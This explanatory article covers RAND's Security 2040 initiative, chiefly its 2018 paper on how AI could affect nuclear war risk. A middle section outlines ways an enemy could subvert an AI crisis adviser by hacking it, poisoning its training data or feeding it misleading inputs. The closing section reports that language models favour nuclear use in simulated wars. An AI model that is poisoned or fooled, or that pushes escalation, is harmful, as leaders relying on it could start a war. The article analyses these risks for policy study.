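# RAND's Security 2040: essays and recordings on artificial intelligence and other future threats

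## What was Security 2040, and what did it publish?

Security 2040 was a research initiative of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit policy research organisation in the United States. Its researchers studied what might threaten people, states and the international order by 2040. In April and May 2018, RAND released the first results, which were short papers on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear war, on 3D printing, and on the accelerating pace of life and government. Other studies followed until at least 2020. The best known is the nuclear paper, which warns that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controls a weapon.

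Michael Rich, then RAND's president, launched Security 2040. RAND's Center for Global Risk and Security, led by Andrew Parasiliti, ran it. According to RAND's March 2018 brochure *Perils and Promise Over the Near Horizon*, the goal was to alert policymakers to risks early and to recommend ways to benefit from the technologies that pose them.

RAND funded the project with gifts from supporters and with operating income, according to the web page for its brochure, *Security 2040* (2018). The money passed through RAND Ventures, which puts philanthropic contributions into policy research. RAND tells donors that their gifts let it take the long view, tackle controversial topics and share findings in "innovative and compelling ways", which partly explains why so much of the output is illustrated essays and recordings. The brochure ends with the telephone number of RAND's fundraising office, so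 its account of the project is partly a pitch to donors. It lists no donors or sums, though RAND adds that its findings do not necessarily match its donors' preferences.

### From one study to several products

The first three studies were Perspectives, RAND's name for short papers giving expert insight on a policy issue. RAND deliberately mixed disciplines within the teams. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) draws on three workshops with nuclear and AI specialists. Edward Geist is a historian of Russia, and Andrew Lohn is an electrical engineer. *Speed and Security* (Bouskill, Chonde and Welser, 2018) draws on a literature review and three group discussions. Kathryn Bouskill is an anthropologist, and Seifu Chonde trained in industrial engineering. A political scientist, an economist and a doctoral student in policy analysis wrote the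 remaining paper, *Additive Manufacturing in 2040* (Johnston, Smith and Irwin), which is about 3D printing, also called additive manufacturing. All three papers rely more on informed judgement than on measurement, so the value of their forecasts depends largely on the expertise of the people consulted.

RAND's writers retold each paper for a general audience, and were involved before the text was finished. Geist and Lohn thank three colleagues, including the writers Sonni Efron and Doug Irving, for "help in finding the stories as they emerged". The nuclear essay, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Increase the Risk of Nuclear War*, begins in a secret bunker outside Moscow in 1983, where the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is monitoring the computers used to watch the United States by satellite. The paper itself covers that year's false alarm in a sentence or two and does not name Petrov.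 The World Economic Forum reprinted the essay in the month it came out, as *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018).

RAND published Deanna Lee's essay on speed, *Can Humans Survive a Faster Future?*, on 1 May 2018, the same day as the paper. Lee starts with armed men surrounding an American consulate and relies heavily on Antony Blinken, a former deputy secretary of state and then an adjunct researcher at RAND. Irving's essay on 3D printing, *Four Ways 3D Printing May Threaten Security*, followed on 8 May.

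The credit note under Irving's essay wrongly attributes *Additive Manufacturing in 2040* to Simon Véronneau, Geoffrey Torrington and Jakub Hlávka, who wrote *3D Printing*, a different RAND Perspective about supply chains. The cover of *Additive Manufacturing in 2040* and the brochure both list Trevor Johnston, Troy Smith and Luke Irwin, and Irving himself quotes Smith as a co-author.

All three teams also took part in a recorded discussion, RAND's *Security 2040: The Promise and Perils of AI, 3D Printing, and Speed*. The audio is from 24 April 2018 and lasts about 56 minutes. Parasiliti introduces the initiative, and seven of the eight authors talk about their papers. William Welser, the third author of the paper on speed, is absent. A second recording, RAND's *Millennials and National Security*, is from 28 June 2018 and covers a later survey. No other recordings can be traced under the initiative's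 name.

Discussion of the speed study continued the longest. Irving returned to it in March 2019 with RAND's *What the Speed of Life Means for Security and Society*. By then, Bouskill had presented the findings at a TEDx conference under the title "Stone Agers on Speed". Her nine-and-a-half-minute TED talk, *The unforeseen consequences of a fast-paced world*, drew on the same work with Chonde and is probably the same talk under a new title.

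### The headlines of April 2018

The nuclear paper's message became stronger on its way to the public, beginning with RAND's own essay. Geist and Lohn's title used the neutral verb "affect" for what AI might do to the risk of nuclear war, while the essay's title used "increase". The essay's opening lines, which survive in a repost, The Living Library's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Increase the Risk of Nuclear War*, describe advances in AI as already "provoking a new arms race" among the major nuclear powers. Geist and Lohn had written that AI might bring new capabilities that could spur arms races. The essay's claim has some basis, since they also described Russian weapons programmes that were already responding to American technology, but it omits their "might" and "could".

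Journalists went further. Browne's *AI could lead to a nuclear war by 2040, US think-tank warns*, a CNBC story that the South China Morning Post also ran, presented the study's time horizon almost as a deadline. Gizmodo's *AI Could Dramatically Increase Risk of Nuclear War by 2040* added the word "dramatically", although Geist and Lohn did not estimate the size of any increase. In a picture caption for *AI Could Force Us Into Nuclear War By 2040*, IFLScience wrote that this was not about "killer or faulty AI". That is right about killer AI, but faulty AI is one of the paper's main worries, since leaders might trust a system that makes mistakes or that an enemy has tampered with.

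The paper's conclusion is much more guarded. "At present," Geist and Lohn wrote, "we cannot predict which—if any—of these scenarios will come to pass". In some of the scenarios, AI reduces distrust between nuclear powers and makes war less likely. The workshop participants agreed that AI had significant potential to upset the foundations of nuclear stability by 2040. This is a serious claim about the conditions that prevent war, but it is not a forecast of war.

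Some coverage kept closer to it. Defense One's headline, *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), attributed the warning to experts and gave no date, and Fox News reported that the scenarios ranged from greater stability to interference by hackers. The researchers, Lohn and Geist (2018), made their case themselves on 30 April in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They called the AI of the day impressive but specialised, and far from the self-aware computers of fiction. They warned that AI could raise the odds of war even while people keep full control of the weapons.

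### What became of the announced projects

In the March 2018 brochure, RAND announced eight further studies and promised more publications in 2018 and 2019. About half of the studies can be matched to later RAND publications, some more firmly than others.

| Announced project | Researchers | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities and Distractions: Rethinking Security for the Year 2040 | Andrew Hoehn, Andrew Parasiliti, Sonni Efron, Steven Strongin | Workshop report, April 2018 |
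| Millennial Perceptions of Security | Marek Posard, Jennifer Kavanagh, Kathryn Edwards, Sonni Efron | Report, essay and recorded call, 2018 |
| Quantum Computing and the Future of Encryption | Evan Peet, Michael Vermeer | Report, April 2020 |
| The Future of the Battlefield: Humans, Machines, and Combat in 2040 | Anika Binnendijk, Tim Marler | Perhaps a 2020 report on brain-computer interfaces |
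| How Resilient Is U.S. Coastal Infrastructure? The Case of Hampton Roads | Maria McCollester, Michelle Miro | No report traced |
| Citizenship, Gender, and Service | Esther Friedman, Elizabeth Hastings Roer, Melanie Zaber | No report traced |
| Security and Stability Implications of Different Economic, Demographic, and Climatic Scenarios | Jacob Heim, Benjamin Miller | No report traced |
| Health Security 2040 | Kathryn Bouskill, Elta Smith | No report traced |

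*Discontinuities and Distractions* (Hoehn, Parasiliti and colleagues, 2018) was the quickest to appear. It reports on a New York workshop on trends and shocks and was published on 27 April, only weeks after the brochure.

The survey came next, and Monique Martineau wrote the popular version, RAND's *Millennials Worry Less About National Security Than Baby Boomers Do—for Now* (2018). At least 80 percent of baby boomers were very or somewhat worried about North Korea or about Islamic extremist groups such as ISIS, compared with about 60 to 70 percent of millennials and the generation between them and the boomers. Millennials worried more about money, with 53 percent worried about making ends meet each month and 81 percent about saving. The researchers were careful not to conclude that a less security-minded generation is on its way to power. When they sorted the answers by decade of age instead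 of by generation, the share of people who thought it very important to live in a democracy rose almost in a straight line with age. Posard thought ageing was the most plausible explanation. If so, millennials may come to answer as their parents do, but a survey taken at one time cannot settle the question.

Vermeer and Peet's study, *Securing Communications in the Quantum Computing Age*, took two years. RAND announced it on 9 April 2020 in *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's Most-Secure Communications*. Experts the team consulted expected quantum computers capable of breaking today's codes to arrive in 12 to 15 years, while the worldwide move to safer encryption would probably take decades. Encrypted messages sent today are also at risk, because an eavesdropper can store them and read them once the machines exist.

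The two researchers on the battlefield project wrote a report with a third colleague on devices that link soldiers' brains to computers. *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels) covers the military uses of these devices and their risks. Breaking Defense (2020) interviewed Marler about the report that August. The shared researchers and subject suggest that the project became this report, but this is a guess.

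RAND seems never to have announced an end to Security 2040. In its 2020 news release on the encryption report, RAND still described the report as part of a wider project on the security problems of 2040, but didn't name the project. Geist and Lohn's paper ends with a nearly identical description under the heading "Security 2040". The most likely explanation is that the initiative lapsed as its last projects finished or were dropped. RAND now does this kind of research in a larger division called Global and Emerging Risks, which includes a Center on AI, Security, and Technology and a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's).

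### The ideas behind nuclear deterrence

The nuclear paper uses a few Cold War terms. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate. A state can use it to protect its own territory or its allies. Protecting allies is harder because they have to believe that another state would risk its own cities for theirs. Geist and Lohn quote the British defence minister Denis Healey, who reckoned that American retaliation needed only five per cent credibility to deter the Russians but ninety-five per cent to reassure the Europeans.

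For much of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union lived with mutual assured destruction, in which any all-out attack would bring a retaliatory strike and both societies would perish. This threat could deter an all-out attack but little else. If Soviet armies had invaded western Europe, an American president with no other plan would have had to choose between giving in and starting an all-out nuclear war. American strategists therefore turned to assured retaliation, the prospect that enough weapons would survive any attack, large or small, to respond effectively. States put these second-strike forces on submarines or on mobile launchers, which are vehicles or trains that carry a missile and keep moving to avoid being found.

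Suppose two rivals, A and B, have 100 nuclear missiles each, and A could destroy 90 of B's in a surprise attack. B's other ten, at sea or on the road, could still reach ten of A's cities. As long as A's leaders believe that, they have no good reason to strike. Geist and Lohn call this first-strike stability, meaning that no state can launch a surprise attack without significant fear of devastating retaliation.

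Now suppose that B's leaders, nervous about those ten missiles, order an automatic launch at the first warning of an attack. This makes a surprise attack even less attractive to A. But then a border clash breaks out, both governments move missiles to show resolve, and one of B's radars malfunctions. The order that made B safer in quiet times could now start a war by accident. By improving first-strike stability, it has weakened crisis stability, the ability to manage a confrontation already under way without escalating to war.

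Arms race stability, a longer-term kind, holds when neither side has a military advantage it could exploit. If one side starts building a defence against ten missiles, the other will want more than ten, and may well build them even if the defence never works. Geist and Lohn cite missile defence as a historical example of this.

Strategic stability, the general term for all of this, is a situation in which adversaries have no significant incentive to act provocatively. Geist and Lohn think its parts conflict with each other, and that a technology can upset it without coming close to making nuclear war winnable. It is enough for B's leaders to start doubting that their ten missiles would survive.

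## How could AI that finds hidden missiles make nuclear war more likely?

A country that hides its nuclear missiles relies on its rivals not finding them. Geist and Lohn argue that AI could make such a country less confident that its missiles will stay hidden. A government that fears losing its missiles may fire them early or build more, even if no rival could have found them all. Geist and Lohn's evidence comes from three workshops in May and June 2017 and an unpublished RAND model.

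### The 2017 workshops

RAND held the first workshop in Santa Monica, California, on 1 May. Many of the 16 participants were RAND researchers in nuclear or AI-related fields. The organisers assumed that world politics is easier to predict than AI, so they supplied four political scenarios and asked which uses of AI might then interest the nuclear powers:

- New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, collapses, and Russia gains a significant lead by the early 2030s.
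- China gradually expands its arsenal until it matches the other two.
- Pakistan uses short-range nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw, which breaks the taboo on using them.
- A collapsing North Korean regime lashes out at South Korea, Japan and China.

The first half of the Russian scenario has more or less happened. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 because its terms allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. Its expiry ended the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads on each side. It is still unknown whether Russia will gain a lead by the early 2030s.

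The second workshop, in San Francisco on 25 May, had 19 participants. Seven described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. Groups discussed whether AI could let a state track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that it could. Another, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these systems, one neural network learns to make fakes that another cannot tell from the real thing. The group thought that most machine learning is inherently vulnerable to such deception, so states would be able to keep their launchers hidden. Two groups are too few to show a pattern, but the nuclear specialists' greater faith in AI is striking because governments turn to people like them for advice on nuclear forces.

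The third workshop, on 9 June in Arlington, Virginia, included officials from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. Eight of the 15 participants focused on nuclear issues and five on AI, mostly AI policy. Participants suggested defeating an enemy's tracking system by attacking its sensors and communications rather than the AI itself. Most doubted that arms control for AI was feasible or desirable, and many thought it would need unacceptable measures such as interning AI researchers. Some AI researchers at the second workshop had been more hopeful about arms control, because only a few factories make the necessary chips.

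This is weak evidence for a forecast. RAND chose whom to invite, and the meeting rules kept speakers anonymous, so readers cannot weigh one expert's view against another's. Geist and Lohn report no votes or probabilities, and say participants disagreed about how and why AI would endanger nuclear stability. They also acknowledge the AI engineers present were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues, so the meetings may have underrepresented the sceptical view.

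### Four futures and three camps

The participants knew of four schools of thought about AI's future. One expects superintelligence, machines that far exceed human ability in every respect. Another expects a limited breakout, in which AI improves suddenly but stays inferior to people in some ways. For example, a program that rewrites itself might improve rapidly until it reached the limits of its hardware. The third expects steady, incremental progress that seems mundane at any one moment but could produce astonishing results by 2040. The last expects a plateau once current methods mature. Geist and Lohn distinguish this from an "AI winter", when funding and public interest dry up. They note that a plateau might come only after AI had advanced enough to cause trouble.

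Security 2040 sorts opinion on AI and nuclear risk into three camps. "Complacents" think that nuclear war is too complex, and the data too poor, for AI to change much. They expect that even in 2040, software will be unable to tell real launchers from decoys. "Alarmists" think that AI will make existing forces vulnerable, or at least look vulnerable. Some participants had worked on earlier algorithms of this kind, and the poor performance of those algorithms had left them uneasy about mixing AI with nuclear weapons. "Subversionists" focus on how easily an enemy can fool AI. Their position can be reassuring, because a state that can fool a tracking system may trust its hidden missiles again. It can also be frightening, because a state that thinks it can fool an early-warning system may be tempted to attack.

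The labels are a little unfair, especially "Complacents", since the people given that label may be right about the engineering. The first two camps also contradict each other less than they seem to, because AI might frighten a government even if it could never find all of that government's launchers.

### Superintelligence, then and now

Geist and Lohn concentrated on the two middle futures. They reasoned that the nuclear balance would stay much as it was if AI stalled, and that superintelligence would make the question trivial. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they assumed that a superintelligence would either save humanity from nuclear war or destroy humanity, with nuclear strikes as one of many possible methods. They added that most AI experts did not seem to regard superintelligence as imminent or inevitable.

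Expectations have changed a great deal since then. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, an essay from a RAND initiative on the subject, Mitre and Predd write that policymakers now face the possibility that AI will soon match or exceed people in nearly all economically and militarily significant fields. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if AI keeps improving predictably with more data and computing power, as many leaders of the top AI companies expect. Other researchers are more sceptical. By late 2026, AI had clearly not plateaued, but it still had weaknesses that people don't have, so the two middle futures remain the best description.

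RAND has also studied whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. In 2025, Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the Security 2040 study of quantum computing, worked on this question with an engineer and a mathematician. He summarised the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They concluded that it would be very hard but not impossible, with engineered pandemics and powerful greenhouse gases as the more plausible means. Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough, because humans are so numerous and spread out that some would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. This casts doubt on the 2018 paper's passing remark that nuclear strikes could cause extinction. A rebuttal from the Existential Risk Observatory, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, objects that an AI that had taken control would have time to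 kill the survivors later.

The 2018 paper's bigger omission is the period before anyone has a superintelligence. A government that expects a rival to build one first could begin to doubt its own deterrent years in advance, much as it might doubt that its missiles would stay hidden. RAND now works on this period, and on 15 September 2026 it published a paper on American strategy. A growing number of experts believe superintelligence is possible, according to the paper's listing on RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the paper's main advice as keeping options open, because so much about the next phase is unknown. Under "Deterrence", one of the seven strategies the paper compares, the United States would halt its own most advanced AI development above set thresholds and would stop foreign programmes, destroying them if necessary.

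Carrying out threats of that kind requires finding and hitting the targets, a problem nuclear planners know well. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher criticises a similar doctrine, in which rivals threaten to attack each other's AI projects. The researcher argues that neither side could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about the other's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) prefer to make the United States more resilient whatever course AI takes. In nuclear strategy, "riding out" an attack means absorbing it before retaliating. Geist is a co-author of *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which argues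 that people will benefit from AI only if competing powers can keep their relations stable enough.

### From better tracking to pressure to strike

Missiles long ago became accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos, so the nuclear powers came to rely on submarines and mobile launchers. An attacker who does not know where the launchers are has to bombard the large areas they patrol. During the Cold War, American planners tried to narrow those areas by studying how the Soviet Union moved its missiles. In the late 1980s, researchers on a US project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into targeting plans for crewed B-2 bombers.

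That generation of AI was not good enough. Geist and Lohn think newer methods might be, because they are much better at recognising objects in images and could help combine data from many sensors. A state with such a system might not intend to attack, but its rival could not be sure of that. In a crisis, the rival's leaders might give in or fire their missiles before they lost them. Over the longer term, they might build more missiles or adopt riskier plans for launching them. The danger grows if the attacker could destroy launchers with conventional weapons, because a threat to do that is much easier to believe than a threat to use nuclear ones.

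Russia's choice of missiles offers some support. Around 2000, its leaders planned to rely on mobile launchers and scrap their large silo-based missiles. They later reinvested in silos with the Sarmat, a heavy missile that carries several warheads, apparently because they feared for the mobile launchers. A silo is unlikely to survive a first strike unless it has defences, so Russia may have to launch the missile while the attack is still under way. That gives its leaders very little time to discover that a warning is false. Geist and Lohn infer this fear from the debate among Russian military analysts, and other motives may have played a part.

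The tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and a nearly effective one might be more dangerous than one that already works. For example, suppose country B has ten hidden missiles, and country A has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. A would therefore run a 65 percent risk of at least one missile surviving to hit a city, which should be enough to deter it. But B's leaders do not know A's success rate. If they believe it is 99 percent, they will put the chance of losing all their missiles at about 90 percent and will think it reckless to wait.

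A system known to be useless would frighten no one. One that plainly worked would be terrible for B, but both sides would at least agree about what it could do. When it is unclear how well the system works, they can reach very different conclusions from the same evidence. This argument is hard to disprove, which is a weakness, because it depends on what each side believes. Debate in military journals shows that some analysts are worried, but not what a president would believe in a crisis.

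The system can also frighten states it isn't meant for. The United States wants to be able to track the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power. Defense One noted in 2018 that North Korea might decide it needs more launchers if tracking improves. Moscow and Beijing worry that tracking systems built to find a small arsenal like North Korea's will one day be good enough to endanger theirs.

### Russia's nuclear drone

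Geist and Lohn open their paper with a weapon that they see as a product of such fears. In November 2015, Russian television lingered on a supposedly secret slide about Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with an enormous nuclear warhead. Most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. A submarine would release the drone in the Arctic, and the drone would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour, evade American defences and explode on the US coast. Radio contact is difficult underwater, so the drone would have to steer itself, and Russian press accounts said it had AI.

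The drone was probably meant as a last resort for retaliation, in case American strikes and missile defences stopped everything else, but Westerners saw it as a doomsday machine. This shows how a weapon that one state builds as a safeguard can look like a threat to another.

Russia has since renamed the weapon Poseidon and continued to develop it slowly. Vladimir Putin announced the programme in 2018 and claimed a successful test in late October 2025, saying that the drone had launched from a submarine and run its nuclear power plant for a time. The *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine of a class designed to carry the drone, should have entered service in 2020. According to Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, Russian military blogs reported that it put to sea on 17 August 2026, though neither the shipyard nor state media had confirmed this. The submarine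 can reportedly carry six of the drones. In spring 2026, Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, noted continuing controversy over whether the weapon existed and how close it was to deployment.

The drone is an imperfect example of how AI affects deterrence. Nilsen dates the start of work on the *Khabarovsk* to July 2014, when deep learning was only beginning to spread, and Russia's worry about American missile defences is even older. AI may have made the drone more practical, but it probably didn't cause the fear that motivated it.

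### Why a moving launcher is hard to hit

A launcher that has been found can still escape by driving away while the weapon is in flight. Geist and Lohn illustrate this with an unpublished model by their RAND colleagues Brien Alkire and Jim Powers. The model accounts for the limits of sensors and image processing, the speed of the weapon and the distance at which its explosion would destroy a launcher.

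| Weapon | Number needed per launcher |
|---|---|
| W88 warhead (475 kilotons), ten-minute flight | 3 |
| W76 warhead (100 kilotons), ten-minute flight | 5 |
| Nuclear cruise missile fired from close by | 1 or 2 |

Flight time matters so much because the area an attack must cover grows with the square of that time. A launcher driving at a plausible 30 kilometres an hour can travel 5 kilometres in ten minutes, so if it can go in any direction, it may be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square kilometres. After two minutes, the circle covers only about 3 square kilometres, a twenty-fifth of the area. With flights of a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough.

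Better AI can shorten the delay before launch, but it cannot shorten a ballistic missile's flight time by much. Attacking 100 launchers with three W88 warheads each would take 300 warheads, nearly a fifth of what New START allowed each side to deploy. An attacker would need fewer if the warheads could correct their aim in the last moments of flight, but Geist and Lohn thought that this would take extremely sophisticated guidance. Their conclusion depends heavily on that judgement, and outsiders cannot check how the numbers would change if guidance improved, because the model is unpublished.

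If the model is right, an attacker can seriously threaten mobile launchers only with weapons based close to them. Basing weapons there would itself be dangerous. The attacker might feel pressure to strike during the few minutes when a strike could succeed, while the defender, seeing weapons gather on its borders, might decide to use its missiles before losing them. Because weapons near a border are easier to monitor than software, Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements not to place such weapons within a certain distance of the launchers.

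### Could the hidden missiles stay hidden?

AI can help the side that is hiding as well as the side that is searching. A state can build decoys, vary its movements or feed misleading signals to the enemy's sensors. Geist developed this idea in his 2023 book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, where he argued that AI might make war more uncertain, not less, because it can also be used to deceive. The book's emphasis differs considerably from that of the 2018 paper, though the expert on adversarial networks had already suggested something similar at the San Francisco workshop.

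Horowitz, a political scientist, thinks AI could help an attacker find mobile launchers and submarines, but so much could go wrong that the attacker would probably hesitate to strike. Drones could watch launchers continuously, and software could combine the data almost in real time. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect submarines on their way to the open ocean. But an attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at once, pass the locations to its weapons and strike before the launchers moved. Tracking submarines may be harder still, because underwater drones have limited size and power, communication is poor, and the number of sensors needed would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as in AI.

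This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon make a disarming strike attractive. It is a weaker reply to Geist and Lohn, because they worry at least as much about the defender. An attacker needs almost everything to work, so uncertainty discourages it from striking. The same uncertainty can make a defender panic, because it has to imagine the worst. Decoys help only if the defender trusts them, and it cannot test them against a tracking system that its rival keeps secret.

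Horowitz similarly argues that the effect of AI will depend on how confident states are in their second-strike forces. The less confident they are, the more likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways, such as automating decisions to speed up their response. He also expects people to overrate a new technology at first and sometimes to underrate it later, once it has improved. The workshop participants also thought that the riskiest time would come just after AI made something new possible. Horowitz cautions that there is not yet enough evidence to test any of this, since militaries have barely begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear systems.

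## What if leaders take advice from AI in a nuclear crisis?

Geist and Lohn's second case is a decision support system, software that advises leaders in a crisis but has no connection to the launchers. They thought the United States was unlikely to give AI direct control of its nuclear weapons, but leaders who trust bad advice from their own AI could still start a war. Computer simulations and data analysis already inform crisis decisions to some degree, so an AI adviser would extend an existing practice.

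### From Go to nuclear advice

In 2017, AlphaGo, a program from Alphabet's DeepMind, beat the world champion at Go. Go is far simpler than war, because the players take turns and the rules define every move. DeepMind was already working on StarCraft, a computer game in which players fight and manage supplies and bases, and the possible moves are hard to specify. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 an AI could play at least parts of military wargames better than any person. Commanders who had seen this would probably rate its advice at least as highly as a human adviser's.

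That trust might be a mistake, because a system that wins a wargame may still give bad advice in a real crisis. There has never been a nuclear exchange, so developers have no real data for training an adviser or checking its advice. They can use simulations and exercises, but these depend on their designers' assumptions about how leaders behave. Geist and Lohn point out that human advisers lack real experience too. Leaders may forget this limitation more easily when the adviser is a machine that has just beaten all their generals in a wargame.

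The workshop participants disagreed about whether leaders would listen to AI. Some were convinced that people would never let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine growing comfortable with it. The split seemed to follow age, though Geist and Lohn call this anecdotal. The people in charge by 2040 will have spent decades letting software choose their driving routes and answer simple emails. Geist and Lohn consider this dangerous, since success at everyday tasks is little evidence of how well software would advise on nuclear war.

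### How an adviser could fail

Navigation software has an advantage that a nuclear adviser would lack, which is that everyone involved wants it to work. In a nuclear crisis, the enemy may want the software to fail. Geist and Lohn describe three kinds of subversion:

- An enemy could hack the system, or alter the information on its way in or on its way to the leaders' screens.
- An enemy could corrupt the data from which the system learns, or behave misleadingly so that the system learns the wrong lessons.
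- An enemy could show a fully trained system something that leads it to a false conclusion.

The last kind does not require access to the system, so guarding the computers is not enough. Researchers had demonstrated it with images, but Geist and Lohn concede that it may be harder in nuclear matters because an enemy may not know all the information the system uses. Testers can play the enemy, but they will miss any attack they don't think of.

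Subversion or error could lead to war in two ways. First, a government might trust an AI adviser that is wrong. For example, the software might wrongly predict that an enemy is about to launch, and the president might strike first. Second, an adversary might attack because it thinks the software will classify a certain pattern of launches as harmless, allowing it to escape retaliation. Even if the software works well and the adversary is mistaken, the attack could still start a war. A rival that underrates the AI can therefore be dangerous, whereas the danger with hidden missiles came from a rival overrating it.

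### How AI could make war less likely

Geist and Lohn also describe ways AI could help keep the peace. More reliable early warning would make a false alarm less likely to start a war, without weakening the threat of retaliation. AI advisers might eventually make fewer errors than people. But a state that trusted its software to predict an enemy's reactions might take risks that uncertainty would have discouraged.

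Better intelligence could also help. If no state could prepare an attack in secret, governments would have less reason to fear one. Allies with good intelligence would need less reassurance, so the United States could keep a smaller arsenal, which would reassure its adversaries. Geist and Lohn say this would require all sides to have equally good intelligence, because a side with worse intelligence would feel exposed. The rivals' intentions would also have to be benign, and officials would have to be right to trust the whole system, including the parts that are not AI. These conditions are demanding, and states with benign intentions would already have much less to fear from each other.

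AI might also help to verify arms control treaties. One group at the third workshop suggested that an AI could be the arms control regime, monitoring compliance and ruling on violations without human input. Other participants did not want software to have any authority of that kind.

The boldest proposal is "radical transparency", in which a government gives its adversary a copy of the AI adviser. The adversary could then see what would lead the adviser to recommend escalation, which might make miscalculation nearly impossible. But the adversary could also use the copy to provoke the government up to that point, or to look for ways to fool the software. Geist and Lohn reply that a government should never assume its algorithm will stay secret. If the adviser is robust enough to be safe in enemy hands, they argue, sharing it might do more good than harm.

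They borrow this principle from cryptography, where a good cipher stays secure even if the enemy knows how it works. But a cipher also has a secret key, and the nearest equivalent for an adviser is the secret intelligence a government feeds into it. An adversary that cannot see this intelligence cannot fully predict the advice, so a government would have to reveal much more than software to get the full benefit.

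As with missile tracking, the workshop participants expected the risk to be greatest while such systems are new, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. If the main advances come in peacetime, developers may have time to make the systems more reliable and learn their limits, but a crisis could come before they finish.

### Petrov's false alarm

Doug Irving's popular essay, which the World Economic Forum reprinted, builds its argument around one night in 1983. Just after midnight on 26 September, a siren sounded in Stanislav Petrov's bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on the screen. The computer then reported five American missiles and rated its warning highly reliable. Petrov knew that the Soviet Union had rushed the system into service only months earlier. The technicians could not find the missiles on radar or through telescopes, and it made no sense for the United States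 to start a nuclear war with only five. Petrov reported a false alarm, and the duty officer passed the message up the chain of command. The system had mistaken sunlight on cloud tops for missiles.

Irving ends the story with Petrov's verdict, "We are wiser than the computers". The case supports a narrower conclusion, because when Petrov overruled the machine, he already knew it was faulty, other instruments contradicted it, and the warning itself looked strange. A better system would have given him fewer reasons for doubt. If the missiles had been real, the same decision would have delayed the Soviet response.

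Doubting a warning is usually right, but may become harder as warning systems improve. Suppose that a system never misses a real attack but raises a false alarm once every ten years, and that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand. Over a thousand years, the system would raise about 100 false alarms and one real alarm, so an officer who dismissed every alarm would be right 99 percent of the time. If engineers cut the false alarms to one a century, about ten out of every eleven alarms would still be false. But most officers would never see a false alarm in their careers, so they would get little practice at doubting the system.

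Irving also uses the word "superintelligence" loosely. The essay describes a computer that beat a leading Go player with a move so strange that the player left the room and needed 15 minutes to reply. It then refers to the military potential of "such superintelligence". The program only plays Go, so it is not a superintelligence in Geist and Lohn's sense. This matters because Geist and Lohn were mainly worried about AI that still makes mistakes, while Irving's wording suggests that the danger requires extraordinarily capable AI.

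### Do people trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's judgement. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which participants who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those who had no aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its bad recommendations even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted them. The aid only gave advice, as Geist and Lohn's system would, though the participants were not national leaders and the stakes were low. Horowitz also gives a military example from 2003, when misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to friendly fire.

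Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI tended to be overconfident in it, and that greater knowledge reduced the problem. Horowitz therefore expects training to help, and thinks generational change might too, because more people will be familiar with algorithms from daily life. Geist and Lohn drew nearly the opposite conclusion from this growing familiarity. Their worry seems stronger for nuclear decisions, because leaders will almost never find out whether advice about nuclear war was good, whereas drivers soon notice when navigation software is wrong.

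People can also trust a machine too little. Horowitz cites Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better weapons. In a nuclear crisis, leaders might ignore software that correctly identified an alarm as false. Even so, Horowitz suggests that a little excess doubt could be useful when the software is meant to detect a missile attack.

### Language models in simulated crises

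The AI advisers that have arrived so far are language models, general-purpose systems that learn largely from human writing, unlike the game-playing systems of 2018. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne says that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that these models already advise human strategists. According to Axios, the US military used Anthropic's Claude during its January 2026 raid on Nicolás Maduro.

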